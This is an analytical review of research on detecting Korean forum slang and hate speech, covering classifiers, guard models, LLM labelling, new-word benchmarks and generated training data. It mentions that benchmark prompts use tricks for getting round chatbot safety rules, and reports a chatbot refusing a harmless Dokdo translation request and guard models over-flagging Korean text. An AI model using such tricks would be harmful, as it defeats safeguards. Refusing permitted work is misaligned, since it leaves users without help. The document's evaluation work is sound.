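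The team also compared two versions of a Korean model called KR-BERT. The smallest unit in one version is a syllable block, while the other can split a block into letters. The letter version can split 꽃뱀 (*kkotbaem*, "flower snake"), slang for a gold-digger, into 꼬, ㅊ and 뱀, which separates the final consonant of the first syllable. In principle, this should help the model recognize respelled words, because a word with one changed vowel still shares most of its letters with the original.

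| Labels on the comment | F1, syllable blocks | F1, letters |
|---|---|---|
| One | 85.5 | 83.9 |
| Two | 84.1 | 87.0 |
| Three | 78.3 | 83.3 |
| Four | 74.4 | 77.7 |
| All comments | 85.0 | 84.5 |

The letter version was better on comments with several kinds of hate speech and slightly worse overall. The test set had only about 290 comments with three labels and 19 with four, so differences of a few points on these comments are unreliable. Lee and colleagues conclude that splitting syllable blocks into letters helps a model detect new slang that differs slightly from a neutral word, but they did not score new slang separately. Splitting would not help with *hongeo*, since the fish and the slur are spelled the same. It would break *teulttak* into smaller pieces but give the model no information about the insult.

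General language models have also done well on Korean slang, at least when given help. Jeon and colleagues showed their 15 native speakers 100 pairs of generated sentences and asked which sentence in each pair better fit the study's definition of implicit offensiveness. The speakers agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's choice 90 percent of the time, and their majority vote agreed 94 percent of the time. Random choices would agree about half the time.

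The test sentences contained real forum slang because the system drew on its collection of forum comments to write them. But GPT-4 Turbo had written the sentences itself, and its instructions explained what community slang is and gave *mamchung* as an example. The result shows that a multilingual model can judge slang when told what to look for. It is weaker evidence that the model would notice an unfamiliar slur in a gallery.

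### Perspective API

Many researchers and websites have used Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, instead of running their own classifier. *ExpGuard* (2026), a study of content moderation in specialised fields, describes it as returning numeric scores for attributes such as toxicity and insult.

Perspective accepts Korean text, and Jeon and colleagues used it to check whether their models had made offensive comments politer. On a sample of 100 K/DA test sentences, the average score fell from 2.34 to 1.30 after their own model rewrote them. Perspective normally gives scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers do not explain their scale. If they stretched the scores evenly over their usual range of 1 to 5, the averages correspond to about 0.33 and 0.08. Perspective would then have scored the insults higher than the rewrites on average, but a threshold of 0.5 would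 have missed the typical insult. This fits the pattern in the home-shopping example, although Jeon and colleagues did not publish scores for individual sentences.

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat such tests. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another one. OpenAI and Microsoft offer similar services, but a Korean site that switches will have to choose its thresholds again, because a score of 0.3 from one service does not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

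### Guard models

AI companies use guard models to check the text going into or coming out of a chatbot. A guard model works like a toxicity classifier but looks for a wider range of content, including instructions for crimes and requests for private information.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested three guard models on Korean prompts that pair an image with a written request. The general part of the test adapts an English set of harmful prompts. For the Korea-specific part, the researchers collected posts from DC Inside and used a language model to turn the posts and a list of Korean social issues into 533 sensitive topics. Other models then wrote the requests. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each guard model labelled safe.

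| Guard model | Korea-specific prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 34.5% | 49.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Content Safety | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| OmniGuard | 19.0% | 52.7% |

Two of the three guard models missed fewer prompts in the Korea-specific part, which is surprising if cultural knowledge is the main difficulty. This is perhaps because most of these prompts use well-known tricks for getting round a chatbot's safety rules, which a guard model may recognise without understanding the Korean topic. Kim and colleagues warn against treating differences between the two parts as an effect of culture.

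The figures are also a poor measure of how well the guard models detect insults. Hate and unfair treatment account for only about 13 percent of the Korea-specific prompts, and the paper does not break down the guard models' results by category. One topic is the use of words like *hannam* and "kimchi woman", but the prompts are requests to a chatbot, not forum comments that contain those words. When three Korean researchers from outside the project checked 110 items, they rated about 92 percent as harmful, so a few of the "misses" may be correct. Kim and colleagues did not report the guard models' false alarms, and a model that labelled everything unsafe would have had a perfect score.

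Their other experiments, in which two language models, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, judged chatbots' answers, are more informative about mockery. In one answer, a chatbot pretended to sympathise with protesting delivery workers and compared them to children playing house. GPT-5 nano judged this safe because it gave no harmful instructions, while Qwen3-235B judged it unsafe because it was condescending. A model that looks mainly for dangerous instructions can therefore miss contempt, even in a sentence without slang.

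Qwen3-235B's judgments also depended on the language of its instructions. It judged one answer about manipulating photographs unsafe when instructed in English and safe when instructed in Korean. Kim and colleagues thought the model oversimplified the answers when instructed in Korean, so they chose English instructions, though they acknowledged that it still missed some nuances of the Korean text.

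Chatbots can make the opposite mistake and refuse harmless requests. In one example from KSAFE-MM, a user asked for a Japanese translation of public statements about Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, and an explanation of why the statements were controversial. The chatbot declined because a translation might spread the controversy. This is the quotation problem again, since the user wanted to understand the statements and had not endorsed them.

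*Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of language models after extra training on harmless data in several languages, compared a guard model's verdicts with human labels on 120 chatbot answers in four languages. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 in English, 0.80 in Chinese, 0.60 in Korean and 0.49 in Swahili. These figures are rough because there were apparently only 30 answers per language, but the difference between English and Korean is large.

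After the extra training, the guard model flagged 13.1 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts. Four people then read answers to check whether they had become worse. Two found an increase in unsafe answers and two did not, so the additional flags could be false alarms, a real decline in safety, or some of each. The answers contained almost no forum slang, so any false alarms were mostly on ordinary Korean prose.

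## How classifiers and language models fall behind changing vocabulary

Forum users keep coining words after a model's training ends, and the Korean classifiers that researchers use most are years behind. KcBERT dates from 2020, so its pretraining text cannot include words coined since then, and the newest labelled dataset in common use ends in March 2022.

A classifier can also fail on a recent comment for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. The comment may be about a president's impeachment when the training data were mostly about pop singers. The people who labelled the test data may also have been stricter or looser about what is offensive than those who labelled the training data. Teaching the classifier new slang would fix neither problem, so it matters whether a falling score comes from new vocabulary or from one of these other causes.

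### Nine million comments from 2024

*From Ground Trust to Truth* reports the largest test on recent Korean text. Its dataset, PoliticalK.O., contains 9.28 million comments on 114,000 political articles that appeared on Naver in 2024. More than a quarter of the comments date from December, when Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The comments had no labels, so the researchers generated labels automatically in three ways.

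- Five classifiers voted. Each had learned from one older dataset: K-HATERS, KODOLI, KOLD, K-MHaS or UnSmile. The researchers tried both KcBERT and the multilingual XLM-R on each dataset and kept the better model, which was KcBERT every time, by two to five points.
- Three Korean language models answered five versions of a prompt and voted. One version only asked whether the comment was offensive. The others added a definition, a summary of the article, labelled examples, or all of these.
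- One of those language models, Trillion, debated with itself. One copy argued that the comment was offensive and another that it wasn't, each answered the other's case, and a third copy decided.

The classifiers marked 61.9 percent of the comments as offensive, the prompted models 83.5 percent and the debate 82.6 percent. All three methods agreed on only two-thirds of the comments, with an alpha of 0.40.

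Alpha was 0.28 among the five classifiers and 0.64 among the five prompts. The researchers took this as a sign that prompting is more consistent than training on old datasets. But some of that consistency was inevitable because the same three language models answered every prompt, whereas each classifier was trained on labels from different annotators following different rules. The language models also disagreed with each other. When the researchers repeated the debate on the comments from May 2024, EXAONE marked 85 percent as offensive, Trillion 82 percent and the much smaller HyperCLOVA X 50 percent.

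### Scores against a majority vote

To calculate F1 scores, the researchers used the majority vote of the three methods as the correct answers and called it "ground trust". The table compares each classifier's macro F1 on its own dataset's test set with its score against this vote. The last column is an estimate of how many of the 2024 comments each classifier flagged, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

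| Training data | Collected | F1, own test set | F1, 2024 comments | Share of 2024 comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-HATERS | mostly July–Aug 2021 | 77.8 | 80.1 | about 75% |
| KOLD | Mar 2020–Mar 2022 | 83.8 | 81.4 | about 77% |
| UnSmile | Jan 2019–June 2020 | 83.3 | 76.8 | about 66% |
| K-MHaS | Jan 2018–June 2020 | 89.8 | 45.6 | about 26% |
| KODOLI | Oct–Dec 2020 (DC Inside part) | 90.2 | 42.5 | about 23% |

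The classifiers trained on KODOLI and K-MHaS had the best scores on their own test sets, but they seem to fail on the 2024 comments. They did about as well there as a program that called every comment offensive, which would score about 44.

The last column suggests a reason. The majority vote marked about 80 percent of the comments as offensive, while these two classifiers flagged about a quarter. They flagged almost none of the comments the majority considered harmless, but only about 30 percent of those it considered offensive. Their low flagging rates also explain much of the low agreement among the five classifiers, since three of them flagged at least twice as many comments as the other two.

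The majority vote is weak evidence that 80 percent of the comments were offensive, and so weak evidence that the two classifiers were wrong. Each method's labels counted toward the vote that the researchers then used to score it. Two of the three methods used language models, and Trillion was part of both. If the language models shared a tendency to label too many comments offensive, they would outvote the classifiers and then score well for matching their own labels. Measured against the vote, the prompted models scored 91.7, the debate 85.0 and the classifiers 77.1.

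### What human readers decided

The researchers also asked five university graduates to label 120 comments, 20 from each of six political topics, and took the majority label for each. The graduates received the researchers' labelling guideline and the labelled examples from some of the prompts. Their agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.62.

The paper gives scores for this sample but not the counts. Readers can work them out because only certain whole numbers produce those scores. The graduates marked 42 comments as offensive and 78 as harmless.

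| Method | Comments flagged | Offensive comments caught (of 42) | Harmless comments flagged (of 78) | F1 against human labels | F1 against majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers | 81 | 41 | 40 | 65.8 | 83.0 |
| Prompted language models | 96 | 42 | 54 | 54.0 | 96.2 |
| Debate | 100 | 42 | 58 | 50.0 | 85.0 |

The prompted models ranked above the classifiers when scored against the majority vote, but below them when scored against human readers' labels. In total, the methods missed one offensive comment, and each flagged at least half of the harmless ones. The majority vote marked 95 of the 120 comments as offensive and matched the human labels on only 67.

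One comment in the paper shows how a language model can be too strict. The commenter asks where "fairness and common sense" have gone, now that the government is refusing a special investigation of Kim Keon-hee, Yoon's wife, that 70 percent of the public wants. The classifiers labeled the comment not offensive, while both language-model methods labeled it offensive. It is sarcastic, but the researchers' guideline allows political criticism of this kind. The definition of offensive language in the prompts was broader and included "harmful narratives" that spread unverified political views.

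The classifiers made similar mistakes. They flagged a comment saying that politicians who listen only to the hardliners on both sides will fail.

The sample is small, and the difference between the classifiers and the prompted models is 13 comments. The sample also gives each topic equal weight, although general politics supplied 60 percent of the full collection, so the graduates' 35 percent can't be projected onto all 9.28 million comments. That figure is still far below 80 percent. The classifiers trained on KODOLI and K-MHaS flagged about a quarter of the comments and may have been closer to human judgment than their scores suggest. However, their flagging rates don't show that they picked the right comments, and the human check covers only the joint vote of all five classifiers.

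### Old words, new topics or different labels

Ageing vocabulary was probably not the main cause of the low scores, because the oldest datasets did not do worst. K-MHaS and UnSmile both end in June 2020, but the classifiers trained on them scored 45.6 and 76.8. The classifier trained on KODOLI, which is newer than both, scored lowest.

Differences in labelling explain more of the errors than new insults do. K-HATERS showed that a model trained on K-MHaS often labelled offensive comments as normal. Those comments were mostly from the summer of 2021, so the problem predates the insults of the 2022 election. If the researchers counted KODOLI's "likely offensive" class as harmless when they reduced the labels to two, the classifier would have learned to treat much of the mockery common in political comments as acceptable.

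Topic may also matter. The 2024 comments are all about politics, and K-HATERS, which contains a lot of political abuse, was the only dataset whose classifier scored higher on them than on its own test set. But that classifier flagged three-quarters of the comments, and any classifier that flagged so many would often agree with a majority that flagged 80 percent.

New insults must have caused some errors. A 2024 comment calling Yoon's voters *ijjik* ("number-two stampers") contains a word newer than KcBERT and probably absent from the labelled data. But the researchers did not score comments with new words separately, so their results can't show how many errors such words caused.

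A cleaner test would use several years of comments from one section of one site, all labelled by one team under one guideline. Researchers would train a classifier on the earliest year and test it on each later one. The results would still need careful interpretation, as an English study illustrates.

Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset covering 2017 to 2022. Over the period, most models became worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying harmless ones. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 76 to 60. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations of words, such as "gammon" as a kind of ham, and miss newer ones, such as its use as a British political insult. They did not try to separate changes in meaning, topic and attitude, which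 they say is hard to do.

Their results have another likely cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it called every post harmless, its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about half in 2017 to about 29 percent in 2022. F1 for a class drops when the class becomes rarer, even if the model is just as good at recognising it. A model that caught 80 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the others would score 76 with the 2017 mix and 63 with the 2022 mix. That 13-point drop equals most of GPT-4o's fall. GPT-4o's training text also runs to October 2023, so it covers the period of the later posts.

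### Words newer than the model

Tests of individual new words avoid some of these problems, because researchers can date a word and compare that date with a model's training cutoff, after which the model has seen no training text. For *KoAGE*, Kim and colleagues tested 21 language models, with cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, using a test built from part of their lexicon of 4,271 dated new words. If a company had not published a model's cutoff, they used the month of the model's release.

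The hardest task gave the model only the word and required a one-sentence definition. Another also gave it one real sentence containing the word. The easiest required it to choose which of four expressions filled a gap in a sentence, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for words from before and after each model's cutoff.

| Task | 13 proprietary models, before cutoff | after cutoff | 8 open-weight models, before cutoff | after cutoff |
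|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word alone | 34.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| Define it with one sentence | 51.7 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 15.3 |
| Fill the gap | 91.1 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 59.8 |

Proprietary models correctly defined about a third as many of the later words as of the earlier ones. One sentence of context helped considerably, but the models still failed to define more than two-thirds of the later words. They did much better at filling gaps, putting even words they could not define in the right gap 86 percent of the time. Models may therefore capture roughly where a word belongs without being able to explain it.

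Language models are weak on new words even before their training cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol has a cutoff of February 2026, but it could define 71 percent of the words that lexicographers recorded for 2020 and only 41 percent of those for 2024. In a closer comparison of five models, each defined between 13 and 30 percent of the words from its own cutoff year. A likely reason is that little text about a new word exists at first. In Kim and colleagues' corpus, the typical word appeared in six documents when it was up to a year old and in 14 at five or more years old. When the researchers controlled for the number of mentions, models still knew older words better. A model with a recent cutoff may therefore know slang from several years ago much better than slang from last year.

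How a new word is formed also affects whether models can define it. Proprietary models correctly defined 19.5 percent of the post-cutoff words whose parts reveal their meaning, but only 1.9 percent of the most opaque ones. A model can make a fair guess at *pogyeom-geoji* (폭염거지), literally "heatwave beggar". It has far fewer clues to the meaning of *Mayongseonggil* (마용성길), which combines one syllable block from each of four Seoul place names. Clipped words were the hardest type overall, and forum users often use them.

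Models also produce confident wrong answers. They interpret the clipped expression *naesegabul* (내세가불) as *naese*, "the next life", followed by *gabul*, "an advance on wages", but it is short for an unrelated phrase. A classifier that misinterpreted an insult in this way would probably not flag it.

The test may understate the models' abilities because Kim and colleagues counted only fully correct definitions and ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting. They used a language model as the judge. It agreed with a human rater 91 percent of the time when the tested model saw only the word, but only 72 percent when the tested model also saw a sentence, so the figures for the second task are less certain.

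The newest models Kim and colleagues tested came out between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 sol defined 57.5 percent of the words from before its cutoff, compared with 22.1 percent for GPT-4o, so newer models know more Korean slang. It defined 19.5 percent of later words, but only 82 words were recent enough to count, and the margin of error is about eight points. Models released since then should know more of the words from early 2026, but researchers can't score them on words from after their own cutoffs until lexicographers or software have collected enough of those words. Web search raised the scores of the three models tested with it but did not close the gap between words from before and after their cutoffs.

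### Words from the newspapers

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in *KoNeoBench*, which tested nine models on 1,785 words that had already appeared in Korean news articles between 2020 and 2024. The best model, GPT-5.4 from March 2026, scored 7.49 out of 10 when it defined words without context and 8.69 when it also saw an example sentence. The weakest, Solar-10.7B from 2023, scored 3.50 and 4.41. Definitions were worse for more recent words, but example sentences reduced that decline.

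The scores are higher than in *KoAGE*, partly because Lee and colleagues gave partial credit and included fluency, so a well-written definition with a flawed meaning could still earn a respectable score. Their judge, a Gemini model, also gave slightly higher scores than a lexicographer who marked 250 of the same definitions.

GPT-5.4 was much worse at working out how words had been built. Lee and colleagues gave nine models 396 blends and abbreviations and asked for the original words behind them. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an F1 of only 50. Linguistics students did better than GPT-5.4 on a subset of these words, and also at choosing the right word to fill a gap. Attaching a grammatical particle to the missing word lowered scores on the gap task by about two points on average, a small effect that would not show up in English tests.

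The collection contains little gallery slang because it leaves out expressions confined to one group. If models struggle with words that journalists have already used, they probably struggle more with words used on only one forum. This is an inference, since nobody tested the nine models on a list of forum insults.

### From unknown words to missed insults

Neither Korean test measures whether a model can recognize offensive comments, and its ability to define a word is an imperfect guide to that. A model that can't define *ijjik* may still detect abuse in the rest of the comment, while one that correctly translates *daedanhasineyo* as "you are very impressive" may miss the sarcasm. Definition scores are most informative about comments like the home-shopping one, where *teulttak* is the only sign of hostility.

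The tests are also easier than moderation in that the prompt identifies the word to explain, whereas a classifier must first detect that an ordinary-looking word has a slang meaning. Kim and colleagues' lexicon contains some pejorative slang, but they reported no separate results for it.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested more directly how new words affect hate-speech labels, though only in English. They took 341 sentences from Reddit and made a second version of each, replacing one word with a new word of the same meaning, so a model should label both versions the same way. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10 percent of the pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4 percent. Perspective API changed its label in 2.9 percent and was also the most accurate. The experiment shows that even a harmless new word can change a model's label, but since most of the new words were not insults,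 it doesn't measure how often models miss newly coined insults.

Korean researchers have tested models on new word forms much more than on new meanings. Both Korean tests leave out old words with new senses, so a model can score well on both without recognizing the hostile uses of *hongeo* ("skate") or the name Hyeji.

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) covers English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense. The team started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive vocabulary and kept only such words that also appeared in American newspapers between 1770 and 1964 and in online posts from 2001 or later. The final list has 19 words, including "snowflake", with 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones between them.

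Citing Zhang and colleagues (2025), the researchers note that language models tend to assume that a word offensive today was always offensive. They therefore hid the word itself and asked the model to judge only its dictionary definitions. The same assumption could affect moderation, since a model that has learned an insult's current meaning might read it into older posts. For example, it might misread *minjuhwa* ("democratisation") in a post from 1987 as a joke about Gwangju.

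The method depends on dictionaries that record the hostile sense, and dictionaries often omit it for Korean forum slang. Franzese and colleagues took their definitions from Wiktionary, which volunteers update quickly, but the newspaper archive they used ends in 1964, so it can't be used to date a sense that appeared online in 2012. A Korean version would need dated forum posts and someone to check what each writer meant.

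## What has been tried to close the gap

Training on respelled text helps a classifier recognise disguised versions of familiar insults, and a definition in the prompt specifies what a language model should count as offensive. Neither method gives a model the meaning of a word that was not in its training data. To provide those meanings, researchers have generated training comments from current forum posts, looked up unfamiliar references on the web, and retrained a moderation model on text from one place. South Korea has also changed its law on what websites may leave online.

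### Generating insults from forum posts

For K/DA, Jeon and colleagues needed pairs of insulting and neutral sentences, such as the two home-shopping comments, to train their rewriting models. Writing such pairs by hand is slow, and the slang can go out of date before the work is finished, so they automated the process in five steps.

1. They stored 92,953 sentences from FM Korea, DC Inside and Ilbe as vectors, so that software could find sentences with similar meanings.
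2. For each neutral sentence from a collection of informal social media text, the software retrieved the forum sentences closest in meaning.
3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the neutral sentence as an insult, using slang from the retrieved sentences. It did this five times, with zero, three, five, seven and nine retrieved sentences, because a few might contain no useful slang and many might include irrelevant posts.
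4. The same model discarded versions that answered the neutral sentence or changed its subject. About 48 percent survived.
5. It then discarded versions that were not insulting in the intended way, through mockery or slang. About 63 percent survived.

If the last filter worked on the output of the one before it, about 30 percent of the generated sentences remained. The finished dataset has about 7,500 pairs.

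This method can pick up a new insult as soon as it appears in the collected posts, even if the word was not in GPT-4 Turbo's training data. But the model has to infer the meaning from a few sentences, and the search matches posts by topic rather than by slang, so a neutral sentence about cooking will mostly retrieve posts about cooking, whether or not they contain new slang.

GPT-4 Turbo rated 500 of the pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The filters raised the average for implicit offensiveness from 2.33 to 2.62. Human-written comments from KODOLI scored 2.55, so the generated insults were about as implicitly offensive as real ones by this measure. Fifteen native speakers rated 50 samples much higher, at 4.20. They may have used the scale differently, or recognised insults that GPT-4 Turbo underrated. The second possibility is a concern because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote and filtered the data.

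Lee and colleagues cut the 7,555 pairs to 2,294 for KOTOX. They removed some for faults such as malformed sentences, personal information and neutral sentences that were not neutral. They also removed pairs whose insults were not explicit, although K/DA was meant to produce implicit insults.

### What the rewriting model learned

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a Korean language model on the pairs and had it rewrite 100 comments from each of three test sets. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's average ratings. Lower offensiveness scores are better, and higher meaning scores mean the rewrite stayed closer to the original.

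| Test comments | Offensiveness: original | Rewritten by the untrained model | Rewritten after K/DA training | Meaning kept: untrained model | After K/DA training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K/DA | 2.89 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 3.26 | 3.55 |
| KOLD | 2.54 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| BEEP! | 2.11 | 1.48 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 3.47 |

Training on K/DA clearly made the model's rewrites less offensive on K/DA's own test comments. The improvement on KOLD's news and video comments was only 0.13, about the size of the standard errors, and on BEEP!'s celebrity news comments the trained model's rewrites were slightly more offensive than the untrained model's. The researchers attribute these weaker results to the narrow range of neutral sentences they started from. The trained model's rewrites also kept more of the original meaning on all three sets, which may have preserved some of the insults.

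The researchers also trained the model on K-OMG, another generated dataset, and on translated English comments. Neither version clearly beat the untrained model. Human judges preferred the rewrites from the version trained on K/DA.

K/DA is easy to update because nobody has to label the new sentences, but updating it requires fresh forum posts and a strong language model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4 Turbo with two smaller open models, the insults matched the neutral sentences less closely in meaning, scoring 2.76 and 3.68 against 4.06. The experiments also did not test detection, which a platform would need to find the comments that a rewriting model could soften.

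### Generated comments as extra training data

Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Generation of Korean Offensive Language by Leveraging Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write 10,000 replies to Korean tweets, half of them offensive. To test K-OMG on detection, they trained four classifiers on a human-labelled dataset, then trained them again with 7,000 of the generated replies added. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs.

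| Classifier | KOLD | KOLD + K-OMG | BEEP! | BEEP! + K-OMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 78.5 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| KR-BERT | 79.1 | 79.6 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| KoELECTRA | 81.7 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| KLUE-BERT | 80.9 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 81.2 |

All eight scores rose, most by less than a point. The largest gains came on BEEP!, which has only 7,896 training comments compared with KOLD's 28,300, so a classifier with little data may benefit more. But BEEP!'s test set has only 471 comments, and a gain of four points there is close to the margin of error. Adding translated English comments instead lowered every score by 3 to 9 points.

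Shin and colleagues did not retrieve anything from forums, so K-OMG contains only slang that GPT-3.5 could already produce. Its examples include a slur for Chinese people in reply to a ticket-buying advertisement, and an attack on supporters of former president Moon Jae-in. Both are common in the older human-labelled datasets. Some replies also have little to do with the tweet. Jeon and colleagues cite a reply to an enthusiastic "cool!" that tells the writer to stop talking and go home for a scolding. K-OMG can therefore give a classifier more examples of known insults, but it doesn't help the classifier keep up with new ones.

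### Looking up the reference

Another approach leaves the classifier's training alone and supplies the missing knowledge when a comment arrives. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *LLM-C3MOD*, for moderators who don't know Korean. Large platforms have few native moderators for many languages, so they may have to rely on people from elsewhere.

The researchers first gave 16 translated comments to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. Each judged nine correctly. Neither could judge a comparison with the Northwest Youth League, an anti-communist group notorious for its violence in the 1940s, or a joke that *Gag Concert*, a television comedy, was bound to fail because real life had become funnier. Both students marked as offensive a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators, whom Koreans widely condemn. KOLD's annotators had labelled that comment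 harmless.

The system works in three steps.

1. GPT-4o picks out the parts of a comment and its title that need explaining, searches the web, and writes a note. The note gives background only and does not judge the comment.
2. Three copies of GPT-4o read the note and classify the comment. If they agree, their decision is final.
3. If they disagree, three non-native moderators read the same note and vote.

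In a test of the notes on 12 comments, the non-native moderators' accuracy rose from 22 to 61 percent and GPT-4o's from 67 to 92 percent. The moderators judged the same comments twice, so part of their improvement may come from the second look. The sample is also very small.

The researchers then ran the whole system on 171 KOLD comments chosen because they required cultural knowledge. The system was right on 78 percent and a GPT-4o baseline on 71 percent. The three copies agreed on 143 comments, so people had to read only the other 28, which cut their workload by 83.6 percent.

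| Comments that depend on | Number | GPT-4o baseline | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| factual knowledge | 61 | 78% | 75% |
| shared sentiment | 51 | 69% | 78% |
| internet culture | 59 | 66% | 80% |

The paper reports a baseline of 60 percent for internet culture, but its breakdown of those comments gives 66 percent, which also fits the overall figure of 71 percent. If the baseline is 66 percent, the gain on this group, the closest to forum slang, is about 14 points.

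Park and colleagues credit much of the improvement to the human moderators, but by their figures more of it came from the models. On the 143 comments where the model copies agreed, accuracy rose from 72 to 78 percent, or about nine more correct answers. On the 28 comments that people decided, it rose from 67 to 75 percent, or about two more. (The paper also gives the baseline for these 28 as 43 percent, but only 67 fits its totals.) On internet culture, the people scored the same as the baseline. If the baseline worked without the notes, as it seems to have, the notes probably produced most of the improvement.

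The main weakness is that nobody checks unanimous decisions, and 31 of the 143 were wrong. Most of these errors were on comments that had divided KOLD's Korean annotators, but in 14 cases all three annotators had agreed. A coded insult that looks harmless is likely to produce this kind of error, since all three copies would pass it.

The method also depends on somebody having explained the reference online, which is likely for a television programme but not for last week's gallery joke. Each comment needs a web search and several calls to a language model, which is affordable for disputed comments but expensive for every comment on a large site.

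### A guard model for one place

Developers can also retrain a guard model on local text. The most detailed example comes from Taiwan, where forum users have their own slang and mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 on prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and on post titles from the gossip board of PTT, a long-running Taiwanese bulletin board.

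The researchers used Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service to select about 2,900 texts that might be unsafe, and at least two people labelled each one. To get more unsafe examples, they had a language model turn safe chatbot prompts into harmful ones, and people checked the results. The training set had 16,267 texts, about 7 percent of them unsafe.

In a test of 665 prompts, the original Llama Guard missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 14 safe ones. TWGuard missed about eight and wrongly flagged one, for an F1 score of 96.5 compared with the original's 67.6.

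Local ways of speaking caused many of the original model's errors. About 69 percent of the prompts it missed were in the style of the gossip board, where users phrase an attack as a casual question. One was a question about how many years it would take for homosexuals to die out now that they could marry. Another prompt contained a vulgar Hokkien word written in Chinese characters chosen for their sound, much as Korean users spell by ear.

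These results probably overstate how well TWGuard would do on new slang. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training data. Most of the safe examples were texts that Perspective and OpenAI had given low scores, and people did not check them. A coded insult that neither service recognised would therefore count as safe in both training and testing, and TWGuard would be marked correct for missing it. The researchers had no second Taiwanese dataset to test the model on, though it also beat the original on ToxicChat, an English set of chatbot prompts, by 64.5 to 53.8.

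The method is encouraging for Korean because it needs little data. A version trained on only 1,078 texts, without the generated ones, reached an F1 score of 95.6. But it wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of safe prompts, compared with 0.2 percent for the full version. Among 10,000 prompts, 700 of them unsafe, that would mean about 158 false alarms instead of 19. The extra 15,000 texts, most of them harmless, mainly reduced false alarms. Kang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they added neutral Korean sentences about skate and dentures.

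### Platform rules and the 2026 law

Naver introduced CleanBot, an automatic filter for abusive comments, in 2019, and Kakao, which then ran Daum, followed with SafeBot in 2020. The Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, which had arranged the expert review of dictionary entries, published a guideline on hate speech in 2023. These measures cannot be compared with the research above without error rates on labelled comments. A count of hidden comments would not be enough, because it leaves out insults the filter missed and includes harmless comments it hid by mistake.

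The legal pressure on these companies grew on 7 July 2026, when a revised Information and Communications Network Act took effect. Courts can award damages of up to five times the proven losses against news organisations and large social media channels that spread illegal or false information to cause harm or make a profit (Kim Tong-hyung, 2026, *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect*). Platforms with more than a million daily users must act on reports of false information, for example by removing posts or suspending accounts.

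The next day the media regulator named eight platforms that the act covers: Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Naver, Kakao, Nate and DC Inside (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Google, Meta, TikTok named under 'fake news' law*). Ilbe and FM Korea are not on the list. DC Inside now has much more reason to moderate its galleries, but its users have moved to other sites before, and some could do so again.

Edaily's *허위조작정보법 시행* (2026) reported that Naver and Daum had added procedures for reporting illegal and false information to their rules in time for the act. Reporting doesn't require a classifier to understand slang, but a reader has to recognise an insult and take the trouble to report it. Regulars who find it funny are unlikely to report it, and outsiders may not notice it. Yonhap's *내 게시글 어떻게 판단되나* (2026) described clear criteria and transparency as the platforms' biggest challenge.

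The act also brought hate speech under closer state supervision. In Edaily's *“표현의 자유 위축 막아야”* (2026), civil society groups, including the digital rights group Open Net and a journalists' union, warned that vague criteria could lead to excessive censorship and asked the state commission that reviews online content to set clear ones. A month earlier, ZDNet Korea's *“혐오표현 처벌만으론 한계”* (2026) had reported a similar call for published criteria, along with education and support for victims, on the grounds that punishment alone would not solve the problem.

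The commission can act effectively when the abuse is open and repeated. In June it called for the closure or blocking of four social media accounts that had spread about 9,000 posts mocking the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery, according to Edaily's *“위안부는 사기극” 9000건 유포* (2026). Reviewers who look at a whole account also have context that a single comment lacks. A hundred posts about skate under articles about Gwangju would leave little doubt that the user meant an insult, while one such post proves little. Reviewing accounts takes time, however, and DC Inside lets people post without one.

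The bluntest remedy is to close the comments. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the lawmaker Choi Min-hee asked a Naver executive whether the company could abolish them. According to Jeong Yu-rim (2026), in *최민희 "댓글 없애면 안 되나"*, he answered that comments also let people exchange opinions. Asked about automated manipulation of comments and ratings, he said that no measure was perfect but that Naver was doing its best, and gave no figures to support this. He also acknowledged that a recent redesign had introduced errors, which Naver had since fixed.

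### The costs of catching more

A word list is easy to run and its decisions are simple to explain, but every coded insult added to it, such as *hongeo* or *nomu*, also flags innocent comments. The choice of words can also be partisan, as when DC Inside banned *kimchinam* but not *kimchinyeo*.

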